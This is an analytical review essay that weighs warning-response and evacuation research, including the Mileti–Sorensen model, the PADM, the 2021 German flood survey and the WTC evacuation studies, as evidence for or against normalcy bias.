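# Warning-response and evacuation research as evidence for normalcy bias

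## What normalcy bias claims and what would count as evidence for it

Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret signs of danger as normal. Psychologists, emergency planners and journalists use the idea to explain why people act late or not at all when a flood, hurricane or tsunami approaches. Most of the evidence they cite comes from research on public warnings. Since the 1950s, social scientists have studied what people do after they receive a warning, mostly by interviewing residents after the disaster.

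In this research, a warning informs people both that danger exists and what they can do to prevent, avoid or reduce it (McLuckie, 1973, *The Warning System*). A siren alone does not meet this definition. Someone who hears one will probably look at the sky or check what the neighbours are doing before going anywhere. Protective action is anything people do to avoid harm from a hazard, such as evacuating or taking shelter.

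After a warning, some people leave, a few of them before any official suggests it. Many wait and check, and some stay. The proportions vary widely between disasters. Forecasters had about a week's notice of Hurricane Carla before it approached the Gulf coast in September 1961, and McLuckie cites an estimate that somewhat more than half a million people left coastal Texas and Louisiana. In Japan, Hiroshima Prefecture ran a disaster education campaign after a landslide killed 75 people there in 2014. *Can nudges save lives?*, an article on messages designed to steer behaviour, reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2 per cent in 2015 to 57.2 per cent in 2018. Yet only 0.74 per cent evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018.

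Normalcy bias is a common explanation for results like Hiroshima's, but any version of it must also be compatible with results like Carla's. The Hiroshima percentage is limited evidence by itself because it combines people living below unstable slopes with people who were in no danger.

### Where the term comes from

Benjamin McLuckie, a sociologist at the University of Delaware, advised the southern region of the US National Weather Service in the summer of 1972. Three years earlier the public had criticised the warnings for Hurricane Camille, and the Weather Service wanted to know what social science could add to its forecasts. Normalcy bias is one of seven general observations in McLuckie's report and takes up less than a page. He introduces it as "what we have termed" the normalcy bias, which suggests that he coined the phrase, although "we" may include colleagues who were already using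 it. He defines it as people's tendency "to err on the side of normalcy", taking conditions to be all right until someone proves otherwise.

He based the passage on two earlier writers. Harry Williams wrote in 1964 that the burden of proof seems to rest on the warning system. Charles Fritz went further in a 1961 textbook chapter, writing that people seize on any vagueness or inconsistency in a message that lets them read the situation optimistically, and that they often keep treating signs of danger as familiar events until it is too late for precautions. Fritz's explanation was that most people "would rather believe they are safe than in danger".

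Williams describes where people start from, whereas Fritz describes what they hope to find, but McLuckie set the two claims side by side as if they agreed. McLuckie then added that the bias causes difficulty even when a message is as unambiguous as possible, because people still look for confirmation and fall back on the normal interpretation if neighbours or employers give them no cue to act. The passage that introduced the term therefore already contained claims of quite different strength.

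McLuckie's practical advice was that if people give an unclear message the most favourable reading, forecasters should write clearer messages, for instance by naming well-known landmarks that the water may reach. Later writers have tended to attribute the problem to how the recipient thinks rather than to how the warning is written.

### The case for the bias

In *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness*, the Japanese Red Cross Society argues that everyone tries to stay calm in trouble by assuming that there is no problem. The Society calls this the mind's stabilizing function and considers it useful because it keeps people from worrying over small things. In a disaster, however, the same habit delays evacuation and adds to the damage. This is the most sympathetic form of the argument, because it attributes the delay to a normally useful habit rather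 than to stupidity or stubbornness.

Field research offers a good deal of support for the first step of this argument. Quarantelli's *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (1988) summarised three decades of mostly American disaster studies. People usually mistake a distant explosion at first for a truck backfiring or construction work, and an earthquake for heavy traffic or gusts of wind. Quarantelli called this normalcy bias and wrote that disbelief is typically the first response to signs of an oncoming threat. Mikami and Ikeda's *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), which draws on surveys in four Japanese communities, confirmed the earlier finding that people interpret danger signs in the context of their daily lives and underestimate the possibility of a disaster. Their suggested remedy, repeated and consistent information, is close to McLuckie's.

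The term is especially common in Japan, where researchers now often treat the bias as established. *How to recognize cognitive biases in risk perception in case of disasters*, an overview from cognitive psychology, attributes many failures to evacuate in time to biases of judgement, with normalcy bias central among them. *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness* (2026), a case study of the 2014 Hiroshima rains, opens by calling it a "significant barrier" between better forecasts and protective action. Researchers who introduce the bias this way take it as a premise and investigate something else.

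### Three readings

The term "normalcy bias" is used for at least three claims. The weakest, a default assumption of safety, is that people assume they are safe until evidence shows otherwise. A stronger claim, biased reading, is that people take ambiguous signs as harmless more often than the evidence warrants. The strongest, persistent disbelief, is that people go on denying danger after clear, credible and specific warnings. McLuckie's definition is close to the default assumption, and Fritz's remark about seizing on vagueness describes biased reading. Popular definitions often imply persistent disbelief. The entry *Normalcy bias* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, does so by defining the bias as a "refusal to plan for, or react to" a disaster that has never happened before.

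By Bayes' rule, a sign of danger multiplies the odds that the danger is real by how many times more likely the sign is when the danger is present than when it is absent. In an invented example, a serious danger is present on one occasion in 1,000, and a certain kind of sign is 20 times as likely when it is present. After one sign, the probability of danger is about 2 per cent. A second independent sign raises it to about 29 per cent, and a third to about 89 per cent. A resident who reasons perfectly will therefore dismiss the first sign, and the danger will be absent in about 98 of 100 such cases.

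In these terms, the default assumption of safety is a low starting probability of disaster, which is accurate where disasters are rare. A biased reader gives each sign too little weight. If that reader uses a factor of 5 instead of 20, three signs bring the estimate only to about 11 per cent. In persistent disbelief, the estimate hardly moves, no matter how many signs arrive or how plain they are. All of these people stay where they are after the first sign, so an interviewer who later hears "I thought it was a truck" cannot tell which kind of reasoner is speaking.

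People's responses as signs of danger accumulate are more informative. In Quarantelli's summary, people try to confirm the danger if the signs persist and indicate that it is personal, fairly certain and close in time. Once they recognise it as imminent and personal, they seek safety. In evacuations the great majority of those affected leave, though some never do, even under an official order. Quarantelli called passivity "very rare". This is one experienced researcher's digest and gives no rates, so it cannot show how many people are exceptions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people persist in denying danger.

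The same summary is less useful for assessing the biased reading. Quarantelli repeated Fritz's point that people use any vagueness in a message to interpret it optimistically, but he had no comparison with cases where the optimistic interpretation was right. Researchers go where disasters have struck, and they seldom interview the far larger number of people who heard a bang, assumed it was a truck and were correct. Without those cases, nobody can tell whether people choose the harmless interpretation too often or about as often as they should.

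### A test for a distinct bias

Delay alone does not show normalcy bias. A finding has to show that people underestimated the danger given the evidence they had at the time, and that they consistently erred in that direction. It also has to account for the quality of the warning, whether people had the means to act on it, and their past experience.

Each of these conditions excludes cases that might otherwise look convincing. Hurricane Audrey killed more than 400 people in Louisiana, and many of the dead seem to have been residents of one parish who believed the water would not reach the ridges they lived on. They underestimated the danger, but McLuckie records that the warnings had not made clear how high the water would rise, so their estimate may have been reasonable given what they were told. McLuckie also describes an error in the other direction in Port Jervis, New York, where about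 a quarter of the residents headed for high ground after a rumour that the largest dam in the area had broken. Because people sometimes overestimate danger, a researcher who counts only underestimates will always find support for normalcy bias.

*NOAA Study Finds Why Some Don't Heed Severe Weather Warnings* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reported on an assessment of a February tornado disaster by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Weather Service's parent agency. Several survivors said they had spent time seeking confirmation and had gone to a safe place only after seeing a tornado. Some had thought the threat minimal because February is outside the usual tornado season, a reasonable rule of thumb based on experience. Means were also limited, since most of those interviewed had no access to a safe shelter.

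Whether people evacuate depends on the difficulty of leaving as well as their estimate of the danger. Someone who weighs expected losses will leave when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that leaving would prevent, exceeds the expense and hardship of leaving. Two neighbours may agree on the probability, but the one without a car or a place to go may still reasonably stay. Staying is therefore weak evidence of what someone believed, and studies that record only who left and who stayed cannot test for normalcy bias.

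To show that normalcy bias is a separate bias, evidence must also distinguish it from two better-known tendencies that produce much the same behaviour. The first is optimism bias, the expectation of less harm for oneself than for others. NOAA's assessors used that term, not normalcy bias, for the survivors who played down their personal risk. A person with optimism bias may fully accept that a tornado is coming but expect it to hit somebody else's street, whereas a person with normalcy bias doubts that anything unusual is happening. The second tendency is following what others do. McLuckie included neighbours' behaviour in his account of normalcy bias, but if residents stay because their neighbours are staying, and would leave if their neighbours left, their decision may have nothing to do with how they read the danger signs. A good study would vary the neighbours' behaviour while keeping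 the signs the same.

Hindsight is another obstacle. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, rejects the concept in its usual form. The paper argues that the bias is not strong when people face an alert, and that it develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of the emergency and review what they did, already knowing the outcome. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how many decisions it applies to, but it is a good reason to prefer judgements recorded before the outcome to recollections collected later.

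### Attempts to measure it

Few studies measure normalcy bias directly. In *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, Miyamura and Tanaka (2016) compared evacuation questionnaires from 2014 with ones that residents of the same area completed right after the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011. They concluded that normalcy bias was holding back residents' preparedness and that having close companions helped to suppress it. However, they inferred the bias from the preparedness it was supposed to explain. Any other cause of poor preparation, such as lack of money or interest, would have produced the same answers.

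Shimazaki and Ozeki (2022) had a similar worry about a related idea, disaster-prevention consciousness. In *Development of a Scale for Disaster-Prevention Consciousness*, they objected that existing scales recorded people's knowledge and behaviour instead of the consciousness supposed to lie behind them, so they built a new questionnaire. Normalcy bias has the same problem, and no comparable scale for it is in general use.

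Takubo, Sugiura and colleagues looked more directly at the mental processes involved in responding to tsunami information. They distinguished a risk-sensitive attitude from a risk-scrutiny attitude and found that the two were independent. They linked the risk-sensitive attitude to the suppression of optimistic bias. More tentatively, they linked scrutiny to delay in taking protective action, and suggested that the motive behind it may be a wish to resolve conflicting beliefs. If that is right, slowness to act and a tendency to expect the best are separate characteristics, and a single label for both would hide the difference.

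The most recent field evidence comes from the tsunami that an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula sent across the Pacific in July 2025. Residents of Shingu, in western Japan, received a warning without having felt any shaking, the environmental cue that usually accompanies a tsunami. Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026), in *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, surveyed 283 people online and attributed early returns from evacuation to an overestimate of safety and to social cues. Normalcy bias predicts an overestimate of safety, but social cues are a rival explanation. Because both affected the same decisions, the survey gives only qualified support for a separate normalcy bias.

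Laboratory experiments can at least control the evidence that people have. *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation* reports an experiment that tested participants' personalities and attitudes to risk, then tracked them as they gathered information and decided whether to evacuate. A simple model fitted their decisions very well, using the average disaster likelihood at which people leave, the variation around that threshold, and an overall rate of leaving. The decisions therefore seem to have tracked the evidence. This does not rule out a biased reading of ambiguous signs, because participants who know the likelihood have little left to misread. An experiment to test for that bias would give people unclear signs of known diagnostic value, ask them to estimate the probability of disaster, and compare their estimates with the correct probability.

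### The 70 or 80 per cent figure

There is no measure of normalcy bias, but a widely repeated claim is that 70 per cent of people, or 80 in some versions, show it in a disaster. The 80 per cent version leads back to *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a popular article published by io9 in 2013, which says "about 70%". According to the article, another 10 to 15 per cent of people panic and 10 to 15 per cent act appropriately. It lists three publications and *Time* magazine as sources at the end, but names no study for the 70 per cent figure and doesn't say which source it came from.

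The three-way division resembles one that the British psychologist John Leach proposed for sudden emergencies, in which most people are stunned, a small minority acts effectively, and another small minority makes matters worse. The figure may come from Leach's estimates, but the article does not mention him and the connection is unconfirmed. Even if it were confirmed, it would add little support for normalcy bias, because being stunned is different from judging that nothing is wrong. An estimate for the first minutes of a shipwreck or a cabin fire also does not apply to residents who have a day's notice of a hurricane.

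The 70 per cent figure also fits none of the three readings. If it refers to a first reaction of disbelief, it might even be too low, because Quarantelli's summary describes that reaction as typical. If it refers to people who drift through a disaster as though nothing were happening, as io9 describes, it conflicts with the same summary, in which only a very small minority are even momentarily at a loss in a sudden disaster. The article's list of symptoms also includes what researchers call milling, which means talking with others and looking for more information before taking protective action. A figure that included milling would cover nearly every careful person who received a warning.

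## The rival account: warning response as a series of judgements

Specialists in public warnings explain delay without a separate bias. A person who receives a warning has to make several judgements before acting, and they argue that a poor response usually comes from poor information at one of those points. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) gave this explanation its best-known form in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The studies covered weather, geological and technological emergencies and varied widely in quality. Mileti and Sorensen thought the field had rich data but no unifying theory, and they set out to supply one.

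### From hearing a warning to acting on it

People must first hear the warning, and broadcasting it does not guarantee that they will. They may be out of range of the siren, may have stopped listening to the television, or may hear only what they want to. They must then understand the warning, which here means attaching a meaning to it, whether or not the sender intended that meaning. One resident may take a flood warning to mean a high wall of water, while another pictures water up to the ankles. People then decide whether to believe that the warning is real and its contents are accurate.

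Believing a warning is different from personalizing it, which means concluding that it applies to oneself or one's household. A resident may believe that the river will flood and still think the house is on safe ground. People decide what to do and try to do it only after they have personalized the warning, and the attempt may fail, as when a missing pet holds up a family that has already decided to leave.

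Warning confirmation, or checking a warning against another source, message or person, happens at every stage. Mileti and Sorensen attribute it to a shortage of information. After a warning, telephone lines fill up because people ring friends and relatives to ask what they think of it and what they plan to do. A person can go through the stages again with each new piece of information, so the eventual response results from a series of decisions.

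The order of the stages can vary, and some people skip stages. The review mentions a teenager who evacuates for the chance to miss school and party with friends, and an older woman who leaves only because her daughter insists. It also cites Harry Truman, who lived near Mount St. Helens, believed the warnings that the volcano would erupt, and refused to leave. His behaviour alone would have suggested that he never believed them.

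The review concludes that people generally do what they think is best for them. An expert observer may call this irrational, but it is "typically rational for the person engaged in the response". This is a modest standard of rationality, because it requires only that an action fit the person's beliefs. Someone who expects ankle-deep water acts rationally by staying at home, and so does someone whose severe normalcy bias leads them to think nothing is wrong. The remark is a fair defence of people's decisions, but it doesn't address whether they formed their beliefs reasonably.

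### What the sender and the receiver contribute

Two groups of factors affect how people move through the stages. The first group, sender factors, consists of the warning's content, style, channels, frequency and source. The most effective warnings are specific about the place, the time, the nature of the danger and what to do. They are also consistent and certain, come from credible sources, and reach people repeatedly through several channels. The 2024 editorial *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti* notes that practitioners still use a checklist of source, hazard, location, guidance and time, which some call the "Mileti Model".

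Receiver factors are differences among the people warned. People with many friends and relatives are more likely to hear of the danger informally and to have somewhere to go. Money and a car make leaving easier. Parents have a reason to take warnings seriously that other people may lack, and experience of a hazard makes a message about it easier to interpret. The surroundings matter too, since a flood warning is more believable in heavy rain than on a sunny day.

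Mileti and Sorensen argue in their review that receiver factors have less effect as warnings improve. Their main example is Hurricane Hugo in 1989, when thousands of people evacuated, thousands sheltered at home and thousands did nothing. They say most of these people did the right thing for where they were, because detailed local messages had told them what to expect. The example is encouraging but uncontrolled, because they compare Hugo's low death toll with what might have happened 25 years earlier, and much besides the wording of warnings had changed in that time.

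The claim matters for normalcy bias because persistent disbelievers, by definition, have a receiver characteristic that good messages do not overcome. If Mileti and Sorensen are right, there should be few such people wherever warnings are good.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

The Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) divides the same process into finer steps and covers the choice between possible actions in more detail. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) revised the model using newer research. The process can begin with a warning, with environmental cues such as the roar of a tornado, or with social cues such as neighbours packing their cars.

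Before any of this information can influence a decision, people must be exposed to it, pay attention to it and comprehend it. These steps are largely automatic, and a failure at any of them can look like indifference. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but residents who listened to Spanish-language stations never heard them.

The information then shapes three sets of perceptions. The first concerns the threat, chiefly how likely it is and what it would do to the person, the family and the home. The second concerns the available protective actions, including how well they work and how much money, time and effort they take. The third concerns the other parties involved, or stakeholders, such as officials, scientists and the news media, chiefly whether they seem expert and trustworthy and who seems responsible for protecting the household.

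With these perceptions in place, a person faces five questions in turn.

| Decision stage | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to? | Belief or disbelief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to take protective action? | Motivation to seek protection |
| Protective action search | What can be done to achieve protection? | A set of possible actions |
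| Protective action assessment | What is the best method of protection? | A plan, which may be vague or detailed |
| Protective action implementation | Does protective action need to be taken now? | Acting or waiting |

Whenever the answer to one of these questions is not a clear yes or no, and there seems to be time, the person looks for information. They ask what they need to know, where and how they can find it out, and whether they need it now. They then return to the main sequence with the answers. On this account, vague warnings are dangerous because they can keep people repeating this process until it is too late to leave.

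According to Lindell and Perry, people who decide to leave may still not go because they lack a safe destination or route, have no car, have a physical disability, or are separated from family members, whom people usually want to find or at least contact first.

### One household on the Guadalupe River

The flood of 4 July 2025 in the Texas Hill Country killed more than 100 people along the Guadalupe River. Forecasters sent a phone alert to the area around the river's two forks at 1.14 a.m., followed by others at 3.35 and 4.03. Raymond Howard, a city councilmember in Ingram who lived near a riverside campground, gave the Texas Tribune (2025) an account of three successive warnings that fits the PADM closely.

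Howard disregarded the first warning "because we get them, you know, periodically". Howard had received the message but, at the risk-identification stage, judged from past experience that it did not mean much. The second warning prompted Howard to reconsider and look for more information. Howard got up, checked the radar, saw a huge rainstorm that seemed not to be moving, and concluded that it was serious. When the third warning came, Howard opened the front door and saw water in the road, an environmental cue that settled whether the household was in danger.

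Howard decided what to do quickly, since some alerts told people to move to higher ground and Howard had a car. Carrying out the decision was harder. Howard loaded four of the household's six dogs, ran down the block pounding on neighbours' doors, returned for the other two dogs, and drove to higher ground.

This is how a person with a default assumption of safety behaves when the evidence mounts. Howard clearly did not persist in disbelief, but his response to the first alert is harder to judge. Deciding whether he gave it too little weight would require knowing how often earlier alerts had preceded dangerous water on that block. A defender of normalcy bias could reasonably object that checking the radar takes a minute, so even a small chance of a flood justified doing it. But this objection concerns his failure to check, and a tired person who expects another false alarm may stay in bed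 without misjudging the odds by much.

Howard is also a survivor who told the story afterwards. Researchers on the University of Texas at Austin's *For Those the Warnings Missed* (2026) project are interviewing people who fled, people who stayed, officials, and visitors who did not know the river. One of the researchers, the psychologist Karolyn Andrews, doubts that people under threat deliberate calmly, and thinks they fall back on habit, mental shortcuts and whatever everyone around them is doing. If so, the PADM's orderly questions describe some decisions much better than others. Interviews can show how such decisions came about, but not how common each kind was.

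The same region flooded again in July 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported two confirmed deaths, and Kay Steadham, a resident of Center Point, thought people had taken the alerts more seriously this time. Comparing the two floods cannot isolate how the memory of 2025 affected people's reading of the alerts, because other conditions also differed. The Weather Service said it had not changed its approach to warnings, but the 2026 flood came in several rounds over several days, often in daylight, and Kerr County had new sirens and better river data.

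### How much of normalcy bias the rival account accepts

The two accounts differ most over why people respond badly to warnings. Lindell and Perry write that poor responses are "more frequently due to inadequate information than to defective cognitive processing". They say the literature suggests this, but give no count of cases of either kind. The claim is also hard to refute after a disaster, because almost any warning will turn out to have lacked some information.

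Yet they also accept, when discussing risk identification, that people "routinely try to maintain their definition of the environment as 'normal'" against evidence that it is not. Risk identification is the stage at which normalcy bias would operate. Taken literally, the remark describes a biased reading of ambiguous signs, because someone who tries to maintain a definition is resisting the evidence. But the remark is brief, comes from an earlier survey of disaster sociology, and does not specify how strong the contrary evidence was. It could describe a person who explains away one distant siren or one who explains away a police officer at the door.

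Mileti and Sorensen make a weaker concession when they say that people "are not easily convinced that the unthinkable (a disaster) can happen". They are answering officials who fear that warnings will cause panic, and they add that people need less confirmation when warnings are specific and frequently repeated. They are describing a default assumption of safety in people who still respond to evidence. Elsewhere the review comes closer to the stronger readings of normalcy bias. It describes people who interpret warnings in a biased way, hearing only what they want to, and an "it can't happen to me" syndrome in which people deny a risk they have been warned about. It gives no rate for either.

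A later restatement of the process, Mileti and Peek's *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (2000), helps to separate a general resistance to new information from a preference for believing that one is safe. They write that people filter information to fit the views they already hold. People with mistaken ideas about a hazard may therefore ignore a warning, but they may also respond when they have no need to. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83 per cent of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

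Three Mile Island is hard to reconcile with any version of normalcy bias that covers all hazards. Ambiguity helped to persuade residents to leave, when the bias should have led them to choose the comforting interpretation. But radiation is unusually frightening, and because it is invisible, residents could not look at their surroundings for reassurance. The case therefore does not rule out a biased reading of flood or hurricane warnings, when a calm river or clear sky may reassure people.

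Better warnings should help a great deal if, as the rival account holds, the problem is mostly poor information, but very little if it is persistent disbelief. Biased reading is harder to distinguish from the rival account this way, because a bias that depends on ambiguity should also weaken as messages become clearer. The direction of people's errors when messages are unclear would distinguish the two.

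### Where the process broke down in Germany in 2021

Counting the people who drop out at each stage requires a household survey. Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) ran one after floods killed 184 people in two German states, North Rhine-Westphalia and Rhineland-Palatinate. Their paper, *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, analyses online answers from 1,315 residents, collected between late August and mid-October 2021.

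Many people never reached the first judgement because they received no warning. In North Rhine-Westphalia 35 per cent of respondents said they had received none, as did 29 per cent in Rhineland-Palatinate. Theories about how people interpret danger cannot explain why these people did not respond to the warnings.

The rest had a warning, and few of them rejected it. On a six-point scale of credibility, about 9 per cent chose one of the two lowest points and 48 per cent one of the two highest. But only about 15 per cent of them expected very severe flooding, choosing one of the top two points on a scale that ran from rain without problems to widespread flooding, massive damage and danger to life. Out of every 100 respondents, then, roughly 33 had no warning, 57 had one but did not expect very severe flooding, and 10 had one and expected very severe flooding.

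The large middle group combines quite different expectations, so it is weaker support for normalcy bias than it looks. Of the people warned, 29 per cent chose the bottom two points, close to the view that it would rain and nothing much would happen. The remaining 56 per cent or so expected something in between, underestimating the flood without treating the situation as normal.

Whether residents should have known better depends on the warnings they received. At 7.35 p.m. on 14 July, a warning app in the district of Ahrweiler carried a forecast that the river Ahr would rise above 5 metres, far beyond the roughly 3.7 metres that hydrologists expect once in a century. The accompanying advice was to avoid cellars and underground car parks, keep off flooded streets, and clear drains and wells. Less than an hour later, houses in the municipality of Altenahr were reportedly halfway under water.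 Officials did not tell people within 50 metres of the river to leave until 11.09 p.m. Residents who followed the advice to clear the drains were badly informed, whether or not they were also biased.

Of the people warned, 46 per cent said they had not known how to protect themselves and their households. This failure at the PADM's search stage can keep someone who fully accepts the danger from acting. Even so, the share of respondents who took no emergency action was low and similar to that in other German floods, which is inconsistent with widespread passivity.

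The survey also allows a rough comparison of sender and receiver factors. Thieken and colleagues used a regression to identify factors associated with knowing how to act, measured on a six-point scale. An official warning added about 0.3 points compared with no warning, while experience of three earlier floods added about 1.5 compared with none. Experience mattered more than the warnings people received, but this result cannot be used to test Mileti and Sorensen's claim that good messages reduce such differences, because the advice given that night was poorly matched.

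Respondents chose to take part, and the sample included few very old people, who were heavily represented among the dead. All respondents recalled their expectations after the flood, so hindsight may have affected their answers. The survey is good evidence that outright disbelief was uncommon among the survivors who answered. It cannot show whether people interpreted their warnings in a biased way, because the published analysis does not compare what each person expected with what that person's warning said.

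### How well the models have been tested

Mileti and Sorensen built their causal model from existing findings. They knew of no single study that had measured all its factors and analysed them together, and they called the model a hypothesis in need of testing. The separate links between warnings, beliefs and actions have more support than the full chain, but much of that support comes from simple correlations.

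Researchers have tested the PADM more directly, with mixed results. Most studies find that people who perceive a greater risk are more likely to evacuate. But Lindell and Perry doubt whether perceptions of threat, protective actions and stakeholders account for enough of the variation in long-term precautions, such as bolting a house to its foundations. They also report that the few tests of the model's causal chains found weaker links than it predicts. In a complete chain, for instance, trust in officials would change behaviour only by changing how people see the risk, but some factors seem to influence behaviour in other ways too.

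*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* (Heath, Lee and colleagues, 2018) raises a different difficulty. It used telephone surveys of residents near a petrochemical site, 400 in each of 1995, 1998, 2002 and 2012, to test whether the PADM's core perceptions predicted an intention to shelter indoors during a chemical release. Views of the protective action and of stakeholder norms predicted this intention, but perception of the threat did not. Residents' perception of Wally Wise Guy, a character used in local safety campaigns to promote sheltering, was also related to their intentions.

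This result partly supports the PADM, since two of its three sets of perceptions worked as expected. It is a bigger problem for an explanation that relies on normalcy bias alone, because that explanation depends mainly on how people estimate the danger. However, the result may not apply to evacuation. Going indoors takes little effort, residents had heard the advice for years, and the surveys measured what people intended to do in an emergency rather than what they did.

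## Does checking before leaving show disbelief?

When warned, most people phone relatives, turn on the television, look at the river or ask the neighbours what they think before leaving. This milling is so common that any account of delay has to explain it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of warning research, concludes that people mill regardless of the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it.

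Milling is only part of the delay. Families also wait until everyone is together, which may mean collecting children from school, and then need time to pack, fill the car with petrol or secure the house. A researcher who knows only when a family left cannot tell whether it doubted the warning for an hour or believed it at once and spent the hour getting ready.

People who check may be hoping to hear that nothing is wrong. In *How to Get Out Alive*, a *Time* article, Ripley (2005) describes Elia Zedeño, who was on the 73rd floor of the World Trade Center's north tower when a plane hit it on 11 September 2001. Zedeño felt the building lurch, grabbed her desk and shouted, "What's happening?" She recalled wanting someone to tell her that everything was fine. Instead, a colleague shouted at her to get out of the building. Almost four years later, she still wondered what she would have done if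 nobody had answered.

People may also check because they need facts before they can act, such as where the water is, which road is open and whether an order covers their street. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors*, a study of online comments about Typhoon Ragasa in China, reports that during the warning phase users often asked when the typhoon would make landfall, how strong the winds would be and whether work would stop. People who ask these questions accept that a typhoon is coming, although those who post comments may not be typical of those in its path.

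Someone who is certain that nothing is wrong has little reason to check, so checking suggests that a person is unsure and is weak evidence of persistent disbelief. *Impact of risk perception on emergency information seeking behavior*, a meta-analysis, describes a theory that people want more information once the risk they perceive passes a threshold. If the theory is right, people who check are more worried than people who carry on as normal.

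### Denver in 1965

The classic evidence that people first respond to warnings with disbelief comes from Denver, where a flood on 16 June 1965 drove about 3,700 families from their homes. For *Families in Disaster*, Drabek and Boggs (1968) interviewed a random sample of 278 of these families. The families' first response to warnings, whatever the source, was "marked disbelief". This is hard to explain on the rival account that disbelief comes mainly from poor information, because a credible source should then have reduced it.

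But every family in the sample evacuated, whatever they first thought of the warning. Families usually left as a unit and often went to relatives' homes. Some may still have doubted the warning when they left. Because the sample excludes families who stayed, it cannot show how often disbelief lasted or whether it kept people at home.

In *Communication in Crisis* (1975), Dennis Mileti and E. M. Beck explained evacuation by the meaning that people attach to warnings. In their view, confirming a warning with others helps people take it to mean "we should go", so a call to a brother across town may turn disbelief into belief. If so, people who confirm a warning should leave more often than similar people who do not, whereas they should leave less often if they are calling to be talked out of leaving. A simple correlation between confirming and leaving would not show which explanation is right,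 because families already inclined to leave have more reason to call.

### Two popular figures

Popular accounts of normalcy bias often repeat two figures about checking, both of which appear in Ripley's article. One is that most people told to leave before a hurricane or flood check with four or more sources before deciding what to do. Ripley credits this to a 2001 study by the sociologist Thomas Drabek, who had also led the Denver work. *Disaster Warning and Evacuation Responses by Private Business Employees* used interviews with 406 employees of 118 businesses, each affected by one of seven disasters. These employees were not a sample of the general public.

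The abstract of Drabek's study reports that most employees responded at first with denial and that their perception of risk then gradually intensified, especially if they lived in a mobile home or apartment. Part of this pattern makes sense if people were responding to evidence, since a mobile home is a bad place to sit out a storm. The abstract does not give the four-source figure, and even if the figure is accurate, it does not distinguish careful people from reluctant ones, since either could check four sources.

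The other figure is that at least 70 per cent of World Trade Center survivors talked with other people before trying to leave. It comes from *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), a report from the investigation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which used telephone interviews with 803 survivors. Of the 440 who had been in the north tower, 70 per cent said they had talked to others before starting down. But "talked to others" was one item in a list of activities and covered any conversation, including a colleague saying "let's go this way". In the same list, 46 per cent had gathered belongings, 30 per cent had helped someone and 3 per cent had continued working.

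Only 28 per cent of survivors said they had sought information about the event. Of these, 81 per cent wanted to know what had happened, 17 per cent looked for instructions to leave and 12 per cent for instructions to stay. About 43 per cent of those who looked could not find what they wanted.

Most of them didn't delay for long, either. Half had left their floor within three to five minutes, depending on how high up they were, and the most common answer was a minute or less. A few took more than half an hour, which raised the average to about six minutes. Some individual accounts resemble normalcy bias. One survivor from a floor in the 60s tried to send a fax, failed, and went back to the machine, feeling safe because of documentaries about the building. But Averill and colleagues could interview only survivors, and people who had felt the tower move were in a different position from residents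 who hear a forecast.

People also kept checking after they had left the building. Newswise's *Study Shows Post-WTC Evacuation Plans Need to Account for More Human Interruptions* describes a survey in which about half of the evacuees did not leave the area at once. Almost 73 per cent of this group said they stopped to see what was happening or to get more information or assistance. They had just walked out of a building under attack, so they can hardly have been seeking reassurance that nothing was wrong.

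Ripley's article is also a likely source of io9's claim that about 70 per cent of people show normalcy bias. It divides people into much the same three groups as io9 does and quotes John Leach on the majority, who do very little. That 70 per cent figure is unrelated to the survivors who talked to someone.

### Experiments with mobile alerts

Researchers who study a disaster afterwards cannot vary the warning that people received. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) varied the warning in eight experiments, reported in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* for the US Department of Homeland Security. They asked participants to imagine receiving an alert by phone, then to rate how likely they would be, before taking action, to look for more information about what had happened and what to do.

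A laboratory experiment on radiation warnings with 155 adults in California compared the standard 90-character alert with three rewritten versions, the longest of which had 1,380 characters.

| Message | Strong intention to check first | High score for understanding and belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 54% | 33% |
| Rewritten, 90 characters | 52% | 44% |
| Rewritten, 140 characters | 54% | 43% |
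| Rewritten, 1,380 characters | 29% | 80% |

The longest message reduced the intention to check by a standardised coefficient of 0.35 compared with the standard alert, or 0.33 after controlling for participants' characteristics. The effect is sizeable, but the sample was small. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly ten fewer people had a strong intention to check than in the standard-alert group. Bean and colleagues divided participants at the median score, so the percentages can be used to compare messages but not to estimate how common checking is.

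Another experiment, with 468 people online, left out one element of the long message at a time. The share who strongly intended to check was 46 per cent with the full message, 66 per cent without guidance on what to do, and 40 per cent without a named source. The participants seem to have wanted instructions. If they had wanted to check mainly because they doubted the alert, the share should have risen when no source was named. The guidance result is less surprising, though, because one of the two questions asked specifically about looking for what to do.

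Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, likewise found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. The same six researchers wrote both works, so the matching results are not an independent replication.

A lack of information explains these results better than persistent disbelief, which extra detail should not have changed. The results cannot rule out that people read ambiguous signs in a biased way, because that bias should also weaken as messages become clearer.

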